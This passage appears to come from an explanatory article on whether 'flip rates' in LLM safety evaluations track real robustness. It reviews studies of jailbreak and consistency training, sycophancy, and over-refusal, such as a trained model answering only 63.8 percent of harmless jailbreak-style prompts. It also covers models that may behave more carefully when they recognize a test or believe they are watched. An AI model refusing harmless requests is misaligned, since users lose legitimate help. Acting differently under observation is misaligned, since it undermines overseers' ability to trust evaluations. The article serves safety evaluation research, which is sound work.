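The on-policy results are strong but narrow. All the training jailbreaks used role-play or scenarios, and the adaptive attacker learned from examples of the same kind, so the results provide little evidence about other types of attack. The adaptive attacker succeeded on none of 83 requests, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. On-policy training also lowered Qwen3-8B's math accuracy by more than 20 points, contrary to the paper's title. Han and colleagues say that offline training made gpt-oss-20b refuse too much, but they don't give over-refusal rates for the models trained on jailbreaks.

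### When the gain is real

In another experiment, Han and colleagues measured consistency directly. They tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion and recording how often the model gave the same answer both times. Nemotron-30B was almost equally consistent after offline training (86.0 percent) and on-policy training (86.7 percent), but it chose the user's wrong answer 12.0 percent of the time after offline training and 8.9 percent after on-policy training. For Qwen3-8B, offline training reduced that rate from 16.5 to 12.9 percent but raised consistency only from 84.3 to 84.6 percent. Consistency and the failure it is supposed to indicate can therefore change by different amounts.

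Neither paper measured flips under new seeds, ordinary paraphrases or quantization before and after jailbreak training. We therefore don't know whether the models also became more stable under harmless changes, or whether a flip rate would have predicted which models resisted the adaptive attacker.

A lower flip rate after consistency training is good evidence of a safer model if flips also become rarer under kinds of perturbation that the developer didn't train on, and if unfamiliar attacks succeed less often. The model should also still answer harmless requests and keep its general abilities. If flips become rarer only under the trained perturbations, the flip rate has improved but safety hasn't. Even when the model is safer, a test that reuses the training perturbations mostly measures how well the training worked and no longer gives much warning of other failures.

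### Refusing or complying every time

A developer can also remove flips by making the model refuse every borderline request. This can make the model harder to attack, so the lower score isn't entirely misleading, but users lose useful answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini with direct preference optimization, attack success on ClearHarm fell to 3.5 percent, but the model answered only 63.8 percent of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

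Greater caution can also move flips from harmful requests to harmless ones. Once the model consistently refuses the harmful requests that used to be borderline, some harmless requests will be borderline instead. A test that contains only harmful requests would show an improvement and miss the new flips.

A model that complies with every harmful request also has no flips, and it is plainly worse than one that always refuses. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only plain requests that the model refused. Without this filter, if the model refused a request 60 percent of the time, there would be a 40 percent chance that the training target was a harmful answer. Training on either a refusal or a harmful answer would make the model more consistent. Reporting the compliance rate beside the flip rate is enough to show whether the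 model has become consistently unsafe.

### Recognizing a test

A model might behave more carefully when a request looks like a test. If each conversation is separate, the model can't detect that a tester has sent the same request twenty times, but it may recognize the request itself. Irpan et al. and Han et al. both trained models on requests from HarmBench, one of the two collections Larsen used to measure instability. A model trained on those requests could be unusually stable on them and less stable on others.

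Joshi and colleagues propose asking for the same harmful content with two prompts, one telling the model that a safety team will review its answer and the other that nobody will see it. The difference in attack success between the two prompts measures how much the model's behavior depends on being watched. They suggest comparing this difference under greedy decoding and under sampling, but report no success rates from the method.

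The results would also be hard to interpret, because a promise of secrecy is not a harmless change. It suggests that the user has something to hide, and it resembles the framing of some jailbreaks. For an instability score, it would be cleaner to compare well-known benchmark requests with newly written ones on the same topics. If the model's behavior flips much more often on the new requests, the model has probably learned the benchmark, whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

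### Safeguards

A tester can keep some perturbations secret and publish the rest so that others can check the method. If a developer has trained on the published ones, the flip rate should be higher on the secret ones. But the secret set might also be harder, so the tester should run both sets on a model released before the published set became public. If the two sets use different requests, the tester needs about 700 requests per set for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a flip rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent.

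If the tester has to send secret perturbations through a company's own servers, the company can record them, so they won't stay secret for long. The tester should use new perturbations in every round and run the old and new sets on the same reference models, so that scores from different rounds remain comparable.

Every harmful request should also have a harmless partner with similar wording, which is convenient to create with Neuwinger and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank templates. The tester can then report flip rates for both kinds of request and calculate d′, which helps distinguish better judgment from a general increase in refusals.

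Finally, testers need to check the score regularly against new attacks, including attacks adapted to each model. This can take fairly little compute for small models. Han and colleagues needed about 45 hours on one GPU to train nine attackers, and another eight hours to run them. After each round of attacks, testers can recalculate the correlation between flip rate and attack success, using only models released since the previous round. If the correlation has fallen by more than chance would explain, they should stop using the flip rate to compare models until they have a new set of perturbations for which it predicts attack success again.
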